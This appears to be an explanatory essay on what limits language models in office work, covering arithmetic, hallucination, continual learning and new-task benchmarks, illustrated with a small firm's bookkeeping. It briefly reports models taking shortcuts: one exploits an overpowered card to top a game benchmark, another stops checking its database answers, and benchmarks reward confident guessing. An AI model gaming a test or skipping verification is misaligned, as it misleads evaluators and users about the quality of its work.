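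In results from 2025 and 2026, performance depends heavily on the test conditions. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared models with and without long reasoning. Both kinds were excellent at addition, but on multiplication and division, no model without long reasoning scored above 60% on a measure of how close the answer was. Scores improved only with long reasoning, which took 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation. Forty such calculations in a monthly close, which a calculator would do instantly, would take 200,000 to 1.2 million tokens.

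*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) tested models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and the Qwen family on the same multiplication problems as text, images and audio. It measured difficulty as the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits, so two five-digit numbers without zeros score 100. Above that score, accuracy was often close to zero. In matched checks, the models correctly read or heard the numbers more than 99% of the time, so perception was not the cause.

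Language models make mistakes even in addition when the numbers are long and they have to answer immediately. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models for "just the answer" to sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits each. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most models made a fair number of errors even at 20 digits. Some models made recognisable mistakes, such as lining up the two numbers wrongly or carrying a one when a column added up to 9. GPT-5 did noticeably better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234 becomes 123 and 4. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which may do better.

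When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually added the numbers with a short script, and most of the errors disappeared. A few remained because it skipped the script or copied the result wrongly. For the firm, then, arithmetic is solved as long as the scaffold makes the model run code. Bie and colleagues accept that tools or training can probably fix arithmetic, but they doubt that correcting weaknesses one by one leads to reliable general-purpose systems. Their objection still applies when the weakness is a gap in training, because someone has to find the gap before it can be closed, even though closing it is easier than overcoming a limit of the algorithm.

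### A shared failure is not yet a limit

Researchers still claim that models have architectural limits based only on their failures. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to add up lists of small products such as 6×7 + 5×3 + 8×4. Every model was perfect up to 12 products, and its accuracy collapsed somewhere between 20 and 30, although the largest model had about 30 times as many weights as the smallest. They called this "a hard architectural constraint", because a transformer has no dedicated place to hold many intermediate results at once.

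The explanation doesn't fit the task very well. The instructions asked for steps, and a model that writes out its steps can keep a running total, so it needs to hold only one intermediate result at a time. The models were also mostly small or dated, including GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3 8B. Before attributing the collapse to the architecture, we would want to see it in newer models with a large reasoning budget, and after training on long sums. The shared threshold could also have a cause outside the models, such as a common cap on answer length.

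Apple's puzzle experiments led to a much larger dispute of the same kind. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on gradually harder versions of four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. On each puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, even though they had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't prevent the collapse. The Apple team suspected a fundamental barrier to general reasoning.

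Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote with the help of Claude Opus. He objected that some answers were too long for the models' output limits. A tower of N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 10 disks take 1,023 moves and 15 disks take 32,767. When he asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, instead of the moves, several models wrote a correct one. In the river-crossing puzzles, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Lawsen pointed out that this is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the scorer had counted every attempt at those puzzles as a failure. He later said that his paper had begun as a joke and contained errors.

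The point about unsolvable puzzles is right, but the length limit explains only some of the failures. At roughly ten tokens per move, the 64,000 tokens that Apple allowed would hold the solution for 12 disks but not for 13, yet accuracy had already collapsed by about 10 disks. The program is good evidence that the models had learned the method, but the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so they may have reproduced code from their training data.

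Slips that add up, as in the forty-step close, could account for much of the rest. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake solves the 8-disk puzzle 77% of the time, the 10-disk puzzle 36% of the time and the 12-disk puzzle less than 2% of the time. This looks like a sudden collapse on a chart, although the model's accuracy per move stays the same. Accumulated slips don't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

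In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran two of Apple's puzzles. Once they removed the unsolvable cases, models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs. The models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they worked through it in stages. An eight-disk solution has only 255 moves, so length was not the obstacle. Part of the collapse Apple reported therefore came from the test, as its critics argued, but the models also failed to execute a known procedure reliably, as Apple had claimed. Neither finding establishes a limit of the architecture, since a transformer with suitable weights could write out the moves one at a time.

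### Why models guess

Models also state falsehoods as fact, which researchers call hallucination, and the proposed limits here are statistical. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) starts from facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. A model can't work these out, and a single mention in the training data is barely enough to learn one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the paper's theorem implies that a model should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong after training to predict text. This assumes that the model has fitted its training text well and answers instead of admitting ignorance.

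Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual grading discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists eight prominent benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

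Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and telling the model the value of t. If t is 0.75, the penalty is three points, so a guess raises the expected score only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. This changes the scoring but not the learning algorithm. They deny that hallucination is inevitable, because a model could answer only what it can look up or calculate and otherwise say it doesn't know. With such a model, the firm would have fewer false entries, but the bookkeeper would have more bills left to handle.

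Mohsin and colleagues claim to prove the opposite, that no model can be free of hallucination. In their main argument, they list all the models and all the questions, then define the right answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. The argument is valid, but it works by defining the right answers to contradict the models, and the answer to an ordinary question, such as the amount of an electrician's bill, doesn't depend on a model's output.

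The theorem also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, because the right answer is always one of two others. It therefore rules out a model that is always right, but not one that never makes a false claim. The theorem still applies to a model with tools, because that model is also in the list. Ordinary accounting software could be in the list too, and so could any future learning algorithm that runs on a computer, so the theorem gives no reason to think that a new algorithm would do better than the present one.

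A stronger version of the result, that every model fails infinitely often, has a small error in its proof. The proof assigns question k to model k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so each model gets one question and the proof guarantees only one failure for each. Assigning infinitely many questions to every model would fix this.

No program can correctly decide, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop, and Mohsin and colleagues show that a model forced to answer yes or no must be wrong infinitely often. A model that may abstain can avoid errors by running the program for a while, answering yes if it stops and abstaining otherwise. They also argue that the number of training examples needed to memorise unrelated facts grows at least in proportion to the number of facts. This applies to a model that answers from its weights. A firm's invoice numbers are unrelated facts, for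 example, but the model can look them up in the ledger.

### When the input doesn't contain the answer

Some tasks can't be done reliably from the information given, whatever the algorithm. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a reliability ceiling for each task:

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) measures how uncertain the correct output is before anyone sees the input, and I(X;Y) measures how much of that uncertainty the input removes. Arithmetic and fully specified programming have a ceiling of 1, so this limit doesn't explain any failures on them. For other tasks, Majumdar splits the shortfall into a part that more information would remove and a subjective part that would remain, such as disagreement among readers about what makes a story good. His framework treats the correct output as a draw from a probability distribution and assumes that the model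 sees only the input.

In the van lease example, suppose an accounting vendor has many clients with identical lease invoices. Half of them use the van only for business, and the rest use it privately 50% of the time. The correct entry then has one bit of uncertainty, and the invoice removes none of it, so the ceiling, R*, is 0. A model that guesses will still be right half the time, which is compatible with a ceiling of 0 because R* measures a share of information, not a success rate. A note from the owner about how the van is used supplies the missing bit and raises the ceiling to 1.

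Retrieval and tools raise the ceiling in the same way, if they reach a source that has the information. Abstaining doesn't raise it, but keeps a guess out of the books. Before April, only the owner knew about the private use of the van, and no record of it existed. No learning algorithm could have recovered it from the lease invoice, so even a better model would have had to ask the owner.

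## Tasks that must be learned on the job

In her first months at a firm, a bookkeeper picks up hundreds of facts about it, along with habits that nobody taught her. Once the owner has explained that half the van lease is a private expense, she doesn't have to ask again. She learns that one supplier sends every invoice twice, that the August card statement always comes late, and which small differences tend to turn into big ones. By October she closes the books faster than she did in April and makes fewer mistakes.

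A model with frozen weights starts closing the books for October with the abilities it had in April, plus whatever the scaffold has saved since. It lacks continual learning, the ability to gain lasting skill and knowledge from use without losing what it knew before. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) argues that avoiding loss is too modest a goal, and that a continual learner should become more competent as the world changes. The learner then also has to drop what is no longer true, such as the rule about the lease after the firm sells the van.

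### How new learning overwrites old

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model on each day's work. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which the weight changes that give a model new abilities also cause a large loss of old ones. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), researchers had shown by 1989 that training a neural network on one task after another could overwrite what it had learned from earlier ones.

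A toy model shows how this happens. It estimates what share of a bill is a business cost by adding up one weight for each word it recognises. The weights for "office" and "rent" are 0.5 each and the weight for "cleaning" is 0, so the model correctly estimates that office rent is 100% business. But it estimates 50% for a new office cleaning bill, which should also be 100%. Gradient descent raises the weights for "office" and "cleaning" by 0.25 each, which corrects the estimate for office cleaning. However, it also raises the estimate for office rent to 125%, because both estimates use the weight for "office".

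Weights of ⅔ for "office" and ⅓ for each of the other words would get both bills right, and training on the two bills together finds them. Training on the new bill alone doesn't, because nothing penalises the damage to the old one. In general, a small training step of size η changes the penalty on the old material by about

−η (g_old · g_new)

where g_old and g_new are the gradients, the directions in which the penalties on the old and new material rise fastest. If the directions broadly agree, the new training improves the old ability as well. If they conflict, the old ability gets worse. In the toy model, the very first step does almost no harm, but from then on the rent bill would pull the weight for "office" down while the cleaning bill pushes it up.

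Studies in 2016 and 2017 tried several ways to keep a model from forgetting old tasks as it learns new ones. A developer can mix old examples into the new training, penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for old tasks, train the model to keep giving its old answers, or freeze the old weights and add new ones. All of these have drawbacks. Mixing in old examples requires storing them and training on them again, and the more firmly a method protects the old weights, the less the model can learn.

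An accounting vendor with thousands of clients must also keep the owner's remark about the van from affecting anyone else's books. The vendor could train an adapter for each client, a small separate set of weights added to a shared model. Mistakes would still be hard to undo, whereas anyone can delete a wrong note. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that once an experience is spread across the weights, it is difficult to trace, expire or delete.

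### Whether context can stand in for learning

Patel argues that this blocks most white-collar work. He thinks employees are useful mostly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, and only partly because of their raw intelligence.

His critics mostly accept that jobs depend on experience, but they deny that the experience has to end up in the weights. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued in August 2025 that this is a systems problem more than a learning problem. He thinks a model with enough context about its user, and enough computing power to reason over it, will behave as if it were learning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in February 2026 that continual learning might turn out not to be a barrier. He said that a million tokens of context is as much as a person reads in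 days or weeks, and that making the context window longer is an engineering problem.

If each of the small firm's 300 monthly bills takes up 500 tokens, the bills alone would fill a million-token window in under seven months, even without emails or bank statements. The scaffold would therefore have to start selecting or condensing records within the first year. Amodei's comparison is also about reading, while much of what the bookkeeper knows comes from doing the work and seeing what went wrong. Researchers can measure whether a model gains as much from a record of its own mistakes.

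### Measuring what experience adds

A good score on the tenth task doesn't show that a model learned from the first nine, since it might have done equally well without them. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran every system in two conditions, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on each problem. They define the gain as

gain = (r_exp − r_fresh) / (r_max − r_fresh)

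where r_exp and r_fresh are the average scores with and without experience and r_max is the highest possible score. A system that scores 40 out of 100 from a fresh start and 55 with experience has a gain of 25%.

The benchmark covers software engineering, radio-signal monitoring, disease-outbreak forecasting, database querying, poker and sales forecasting. Each domain has regularities that a system can discover only by working in it. The database, for example, stores the prices of electronics in cents and all other prices in dollars, under obscure table names. The system answers 40 questions about the database and may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each. Its score is the share of those 15 queries that it leaves unused, so going from 12 queries to 3 would raise the score from 20% to 80%. Halfway through, the table names and column formats change, so part of what the system has learned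 becomes wrong.

The best system was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window and no other memory. Its gain was 25.4%, so experience gave it about a quarter of the improvement that was possible. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning outperforms dedicated memory systems. Their gains for the models they tested with more than one kind of memory, leaving out the commercial coding assistants, support most of that:

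| Model | Whole history | Own notepad | Retrieved memories (Mem0) | Edited playbook (ACE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | not tested | not tested |

For Sonnet and GPT-5.4, keeping the whole history was clearly better than keeping notes. It was not better than retrieval on this measure, though it had a higher total score than Mem0 (20.1% against 15.1%, with wide and overlapping margins of error). For Gemini, the notepad was slightly better than the whole history. The playbook was the most expensive system, at about $63 per run, compared with $18 for GPT-5.4 with its whole history.

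The test also suits plain in-context learning, because the sequences contain only tens of problems and most of the history fits in the context window, whereas a firm's records over several years would not. Still, the results show that the models fail to use experience even when they have all of it in context. Systems often stuck to wrong beliefs they had formed early, despite feedback that their answers were wrong. None of them learned much on the outbreak studies, although experts had confirmed that there were regularities to find.

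*MemoryArena* (2026) tests agents on shopping, travel planning, search, mathematics and physics tasks whose later steps depend on earlier ones. Replacing the model with Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised scores a little, but success rates stayed low and the comparison between long context, memory systems and retrieval did not change. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes another benchmark, AgentCL, which arranges coding, research and reasoning tasks in controlled sequences to test whether agents can combine what they learned on separate tasks.

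### Five levels of professional work

*Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks from 89 occupations, each with five levels. In one task, the agent first reviews a chip design and later needs its findings to diagnose a bug, fix it and write to customers about it. To pass a level and reach the next, an agent must satisfy every item on a checklist that averages 27 items. The model's weights stay fixed, but the scaffold can carry notes and skills from one task to the next.

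The researchers tested 17 model-scaffold pairings in two trials. In the first, agents had one attempt at each level. In the second, an agent that failed was told which broad category of the checklist it had failed on and could try once more. The median pairing completed 5.3 percentage points more of the levels in the second trial. The highest-scoring pairing, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, rose from 42.2% to 47.7%, and Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 27.0% to 40.2%.

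The 5.3 points don't measure learning over time, because an agent with a second attempt will sometimes succeed by luck, and the feedback helps it correct the work at hand whether or not it remembers anything afterwards. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges this and describes how to settle the question by repeating the test with the scaffold's memory wiped before each task.

The 47.7% also understates how well the best system, Opus 5, did on the levels it attempted, because levels it never reached count as failures. Opus 5 passed 286 of the 600 levels but attempted only 378, so it passed about 76% of those it attempted. A model that meets each checklist item 99% of the time, independently, would pass a 27-item level 76% of the time, so ordinary slips could explain a failure rate of this size without any failure to learn. An employer would care more about how often the agent completed the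 whole sequence, which Opus 5 did on 28 of the 120 tasks.

The scaffold made a large difference. When allowed a second attempt, the same six models completed an average of 28.2% of levels with Hermes-Agent and 16.8% with OpenClaw. Hermes-Agent may store experience better, or it may just be better at running the tasks.

### A board game that models learned to play

The most striking change within 2026 came from tests on a card game, Earthborne Rangers. In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had models play it up to 30 times in a row. Players explore a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. Epoch AI let the models take notes and told them that only the last fifth of their games would count.

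The models' scores stayed flat. Players lose cards to "fatigue" and the day ends when the cards run out, so good play means avoiding fatigue. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round and a player who moves at random loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1, and neither improved over its games. Epoch then gave the models an experienced player's advice, which added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide with step-by-step instructions later helped more. The models' own notes were not the whole problem, because the models also made limited use of good notes. A firm can run the same check by having its bookkeeper write the model's notes.

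Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures learning as the best of two scored games after eight practice games, minus the best of two games with no practice. In July, these learning scores were zero or negative. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Epoch also recruited 15 people to play under similar conditions, and 13 finished. The best models now average higher scores than the median person.

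GPT-6 Astra made one of the gains through a shortcut. According to Epoch AI, it got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch has since banned the card, which the best human player had also used. Finding it was a legitimate success, but it let the model skip much of the planning that the game was supposed to test.

These results are evidence that notes can support some learning. They also show that negative results in this area can quickly go out of date. But the learning is narrow. The game has fixed rules, each attempt starts from the same position, and mistakes during practice carry no penalty. Epoch stopped running a longer, 18-game version because the extra practice had little effect, whereas people can need dozens of games to master the game.

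Epoch's figures may understate how much notes can help. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark in July, found that agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of strategy. It suggested forcing agents to reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch declined because it wanted to measure whether models would do this unprompted. A firm doesn't need to measure that, so it could build the step into its scaffold.

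### Keeping the history or writing notes

Ways of storing experience differ in what they keep and how they fail. Two studies compare several of them under the same rules. Both use small open models, whose weights outsiders can change.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* took Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, through a series of stages and retested it on all of them after each one to measure how much it forgot. For example, a model that scores 60% on the first task right after learning it and 45% at the end of the series has lost 15 points. The stages covered unrelated skills, changed facts and stock-market forecasts, and a further test used sequences of actions in a mail program.

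Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues at Apple and UC San Diego tested the slightly larger Qwen3.5-9B in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (November 2026). They gave it 109 tasks in four settings: repairing one software library, managing files through an app, measuring temperatures in a simulated laboratory, and fixing queries to one database. They scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier ones.

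The simplest method is to put past attempts and their outcomes back into the context window. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' tests, the best version of this method raised the average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, the largest gain from any single method. It added one successful attempt per task until the allotted space was full. The model no longer had to rediscover how the app or the laboratory worked, and it finished in fewer steps.

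On the database tasks, the model also increasingly submitted an answer without running a single query to test it. Those tasks gained least from the history, going from 28.5% to 32.7%. Similarly, a bookkeeping model that has seen five clean reconciliations might learn where everything is but stop checking whether this month's figures agree.

Notes take up less space than the full history, but someone has to decide what to keep before knowing what will matter. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested two automated ways of keeping notes. GEPA rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE adds and removes items in a playbook. GEPA raised accuracy on financial questions by almost 40%, but most of the gain disappeared after it rewrote the instructions for biology. The same happened with ACE to a lesser degree. A firm could avoid much of this loss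 by keeping separate notes for each job.

Notes helped more when the job stayed the same. In the mail program, the tasks were chains of steps in which later steps depended on earlier ones, such as renaming a label and then applying it. ACE's playbook of notes raised a larger Qwen model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The success rate fell towards zero by ten steps, with or without the playbook.

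Rewriting can also damage good notes. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compares notes that a model writes from all its experience at once with notes that it updates batch by batch. The practical remedy is to keep the original records so that a later model can write new notes from them.

### Retrieval and compression

Retrieval keeps the records outside the model. The scaffold stores each fact or episode, searches the store when a new task comes in, and puts the best matches into the context window. The store can grow without limit, and the firm can correct or delete single entries. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes how the system can still effectively forget an old entry, which stays in the store but drops down the search results as similar ones pile up, until it no longer reaches the model.

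In the van example, retrieval works if a search based on the lease invoice finds the owner's remark. It probably will if the remark mentions the van, but it may not if the owner said "I take it to the coast most weekends". Retrieval also does little for skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging which differences are worth investigating.

Compression shortens a long history, commonly through compaction, the kind of session summary that Claude Code uses. Epoch found that the best point to start compaction depends on the model. When compaction began at 250,000 tokens instead of near the end of the context window, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher on the card game, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Keeping more of the raw history is therefore not always better, and a firm that changes models should test this setting again.

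Other methods compress text into numbers. Cartridges trains a small component that stands in for a long document, and In-place TTT changes the model's weights and resets them after each input. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, both caused less forgetting than the notes, but neither learned new tasks well, as one would expect from methods designed to reduce the compute needed to read long text. They suit a firm with a long manual that the model must consult every day.

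### Writing experience into the weights

Self-distillation trains a model to behave as if it had notes in its context window when it doesn't. *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that does this repeatedly. The model attempts some tasks, and a language model turns the attempts into written lessons. Training then adjusts the weights of a copy without the lessons until it behaves like the model with the lessons in its context window. The process repeats with the newly trained model.

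Only self-distillation finished the series of unrelated skills with all three scores at or above their starting levels. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the teacher is the model from the previous stage, so each update also pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour.

That same pull becomes a weakness when facts change. The researchers used monthly copies of Wikipedia to train the model on 500 facts that had changed each month, then tested it on those facts and on others that had stayed the same. With self-distillation, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, but only 0.24, and its score on the unchanged facts also fell. The comparison doesn't include retrieval, the obvious tool here, since a model that can look up the current page doesn't need to memorise it.

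Self-distillation did worse in Mirtaheri and colleagues' study, where it lowered the average success rate from 28.8% to 27.1% and the success rate on file-management tasks from 57.7% to 44.8%. They suggest that the teacher has less need to explore because it sees a successful attempt or other feedback. The student may copy the teacher's confidence without having that information, and so learn not to look for it.

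Online reinforcement learning keeps training the model on scored attempts while it is in use. On the changed Wikipedia facts, it was the only weight-updating method that learned new facts without a matching loss on the old ones, although the average improvement was just 1.6 points. It did badly at predicting from companies' annual reports whether their shares would rise in the next 30 days. Luck strongly affects such outcomes, so poor reasoning was often rewarded. Self-distillation did better on this task, and its accuracy on later years rose to about 62%. Fewer later years remain as training advances, so part of that rise may reflect which years were left.

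In Mirtaheri and colleagues' study, online reinforcement learning alone raised average success from 28.8% to 37.0%. Adding it to the best form of replayed history raised success from 49.4% to 51.6%, a small gain given the margins of error. With both, the model still used its history to avoid needless searching, but it began to check its work again. On a task that involved splitting a $119 electricity bill among roommates, it succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts with history alone and in all 16 once reinforcement learning was added. It also looked over the payment requests before finishing far more often.

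The bookkeeper's job offers much less to learn from than these experiments. The researchers let the model attempt each task at least 16 times, in fresh copies of the environment, and an automatic grader scored the attempts. The firm closes its March books only once, nobody grades the result straight away, and an error may surface only when the accountant prepares the annual tax return. The vendor could build a copy of the firm's books for practice, but it would then be relying on an artificial environment instead of experience on the job.

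How far these results apply to the best models is also uncertain. The evidence on notes and long context includes leading commercial models, but the evidence here on changing weights comes from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Larger models may write better lessons and judge their own work better, which would help self-distillation. They are also better at learning from context, which would leave less to gain from changing their weights.

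### A proposed change to the architecture

All these methods keep the same basic design. In November 2025, Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed changing it in *Nested Learning*. Their design, Hope, puts several kinds of memory between the fast-changing context window and the fixed weights. Some blocks of weights update after short stretches of text and others only after much longer ones, so the slower blocks can keep what the faster ones overwrite. The model also partly learns how to update itself.

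For the firm, a fast block might store the details of today's invoices and a slow one the supplier's habits. Nobody would have to decide in advance which remarks to write down. The owner's remark about the van would still be hard to retain, because it is made once but must be remembered for years, and a slow block is the least likely to store information that appears only once.

Behrouz and colleagues reported that Hope predicted text better than ordinary transformers of similar size and coped well with long inputs. The models in those tests had at most about 1.3 billion weights. The results are evidence that the design works as a language model, but they don't show that a large version would get better at a job over months. A direct test would be to assign the same year of work to Hope and to an ordinary model with good notes, then compare how well each performed in its first and last months.

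## Tasks unlike anything in the training data

Suppose the firm receives its first government grant, $30,000 towards an electric van, and must repay part of the money if it sells the van within five years. The bookkeeper has never recorded a grant like this. She reads the conditions, compares them with the loans and prepayments she already knows, asks the accountant one question and records the grant correctly. The next grant has different conditions, and she records it correctly without asking.

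A model could fail here because of poor sample efficiency, if it needs a great many examples to learn how to record grants. It could also fail because of poor generalisation, if it learns to record one sort of grant but makes mistakes on another. These are separate weaknesses, though people often treat them as one. Douglas's concession that models may need more experience than people was about sample efficiency, while Sutskever's complaint was, strictly, about generalisation.

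Some models need many examples to learn a task, and others learn only the type of case their examples cover. Both weaknesses matter most where data is scarce. For example, one model might need 5,000 worked examples before it can record any grant reliably, but then handle every type. Another might need only 50 per type, but there are 100 types, and examples of one type don't help it with the others. An accounting vendor would need 5,000 examples to cover all grants with either model. A vendor with thousands of clients could probably collect them, so either weakness would only cost it money. With just 60 examples, the first model couldn't record any grant reliably, and the second could record one type at best.

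A task can be new to the firm but still appear in the model's training data. Accounting textbooks explain grants at length, so a model has probably been trained on more text about them than the bookkeeper has read. The training data is less likely to cover an informal deal in which a neighbour stores the van in exchange for free repairs.

### What the human-machine ratios count

Published comparisons can show a very large gap between how much experience people and machines need. Transformer compares the 50 supervised hours a Florida teenager must log before getting a driving licence with the more than 200 million miles Waymo's self-driving system has covered. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the teenager drives 1,500 miles, so the ratio is about 130,000 to 1.

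That figure depends heavily on what one counts. The teenager had already spent 16 years learning to see, move and guess what other people will do, or about 93,000 hours at 16 waking hours a day. Waymo's miles, at the same speed, come to 6.7 million hours, so counting those earlier hours lowers the ratio to about 70 to 1. Evolution also prepared the teenager's brain, and nobody knows how to express that in hours.

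Waymo's total includes every trip since the cars became good enough to carry passengers, which makes the ratio too high, but it leaves out billions of simulated miles, which makes the ratio too low. The standards also differ, since the teenager only had to pass a test.

Waymo's system probably does need far more driving than a person, but we can't work out how much more from these numbers. They are even weaker evidence about language models, which learn in a different way. Comparing the words a child hears with the words in a model's training data has a similar flaw, because the model starts from random weights and its training has to cover far more than one person's upbringing does, including law, medicine and a dozen programming languages.

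### Three theories of what is missing

François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The skills it already has don't count, since enough practice could have produced them. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which he co-wrote, applies this definition to models that reason before they answer. According to the paper, these models can automate any domain that they know enough about from training and that gives an exact signal of whether an answer is correct. People, by contrast, can reason about things they know almost nothing about.

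This theory predicts that models will fail at even simple tasks if they are unfamiliar enough, and that training in one domain will barely improve performance in another. Most bookkeeping is familiar and can be trained on directly, so the theory gives no reason to think models can't learn to do it. It is less clear whether they could learn to handle the deal with the neighbour.

The model of cause and effect that Yann LeCun says is missing is usually called a world model. In a March 2026 paper, summarised in The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, he, Emmanuel Dupoux and Jitendra Malik distinguish learning by observation from learning by action. Learning by observation, which includes text prediction, scales well but can't separate causes from correlations. Learning by action, through trial and error, can discover causes but takes an enormous number of attempts. In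 animals, the two kinds of learning help each other, and a control system determines what to pay attention to and when to explore, whereas in AI, engineers make those decisions.

LeCun and his co-authors would expect current models to do badly when conditions differ from those in training, and when they have to find out what causes what. For example, a ledger might show that customers pay late when the firm invoices them on Fridays. The day may be the cause, or the firm may happen to bill its slowest customers on Fridays. The ledger alone may not be enough to tell which, but the firm could find out by sending some of the invoices on Mondays.

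LeCun's own design, called JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every word or pixel. According to Transformer, a robot running one version of it could move objects it had never seen before when told to. This is a useful but fairly limited kind of generalisation. Transformer also points out that world models and reinforcement learning could each succeed without the other.

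Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes their "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always an approximation that it has to keep updating. They call synthetic data "a big mistake", and Sutton estimates that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

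On this theory, a model trained in simulated firms would start well and then get worse as suppliers, prices and tax rules changed. It would also miss whatever the simulator left out. Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. Oak Lab says it aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, but it has not done so yet.

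### Learning from the context window

Those who think current methods are enough can reply that this objection is about the wrong kind of learning. Training is slow because each example shifts the weights only slightly, but in-context learning can work from very few examples. If the firm gives a model the grant's conditions and one worked entry, the model may well record the second grant correctly. On this view, training corresponds to human evolution and schooling, so the examples in the context window should be compared with the examples a new employee needs.

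This is a good reply to the driving ratio, which compares a person's last stage of learning with all of a machine's training, but it doesn't show how much a model can learn in context. If Chollet is right, a few examples are enough only when the model already knows a lot about the subject, and they mostly indicate which of its existing skills to use.

A firm can test this on a small scale by inventing a transaction with its own rules, giving the rules and one example to both the model and a new bookkeeper, and comparing how they handle a case with a complication the example didn't have. A proper test requires building many tasks that resemble nothing in the training data and counting how much experience people and models need to learn each one.

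### A game without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 for this purpose. It consists of 135 small video games from an in-house studio. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and in some games can also click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games wait for each move, so reflexes don't matter. They contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and a player needs only basic ideas such as persistent objects, symmetry and gravity.

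Each game has several levels, starting with an easy tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned. To keep the games distinct, the studio checked whether one program that solved two games could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. The Foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept the other 110 private, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for a competition. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones.

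The Foundation tested candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco, with ten people per game. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes. The Foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed all its levels. A typical person doesn't complete every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the Foundation's logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

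The score depends on how many actions a player takes, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates with learning efficiency. For each level that a model completes,

level score = (h / a)²

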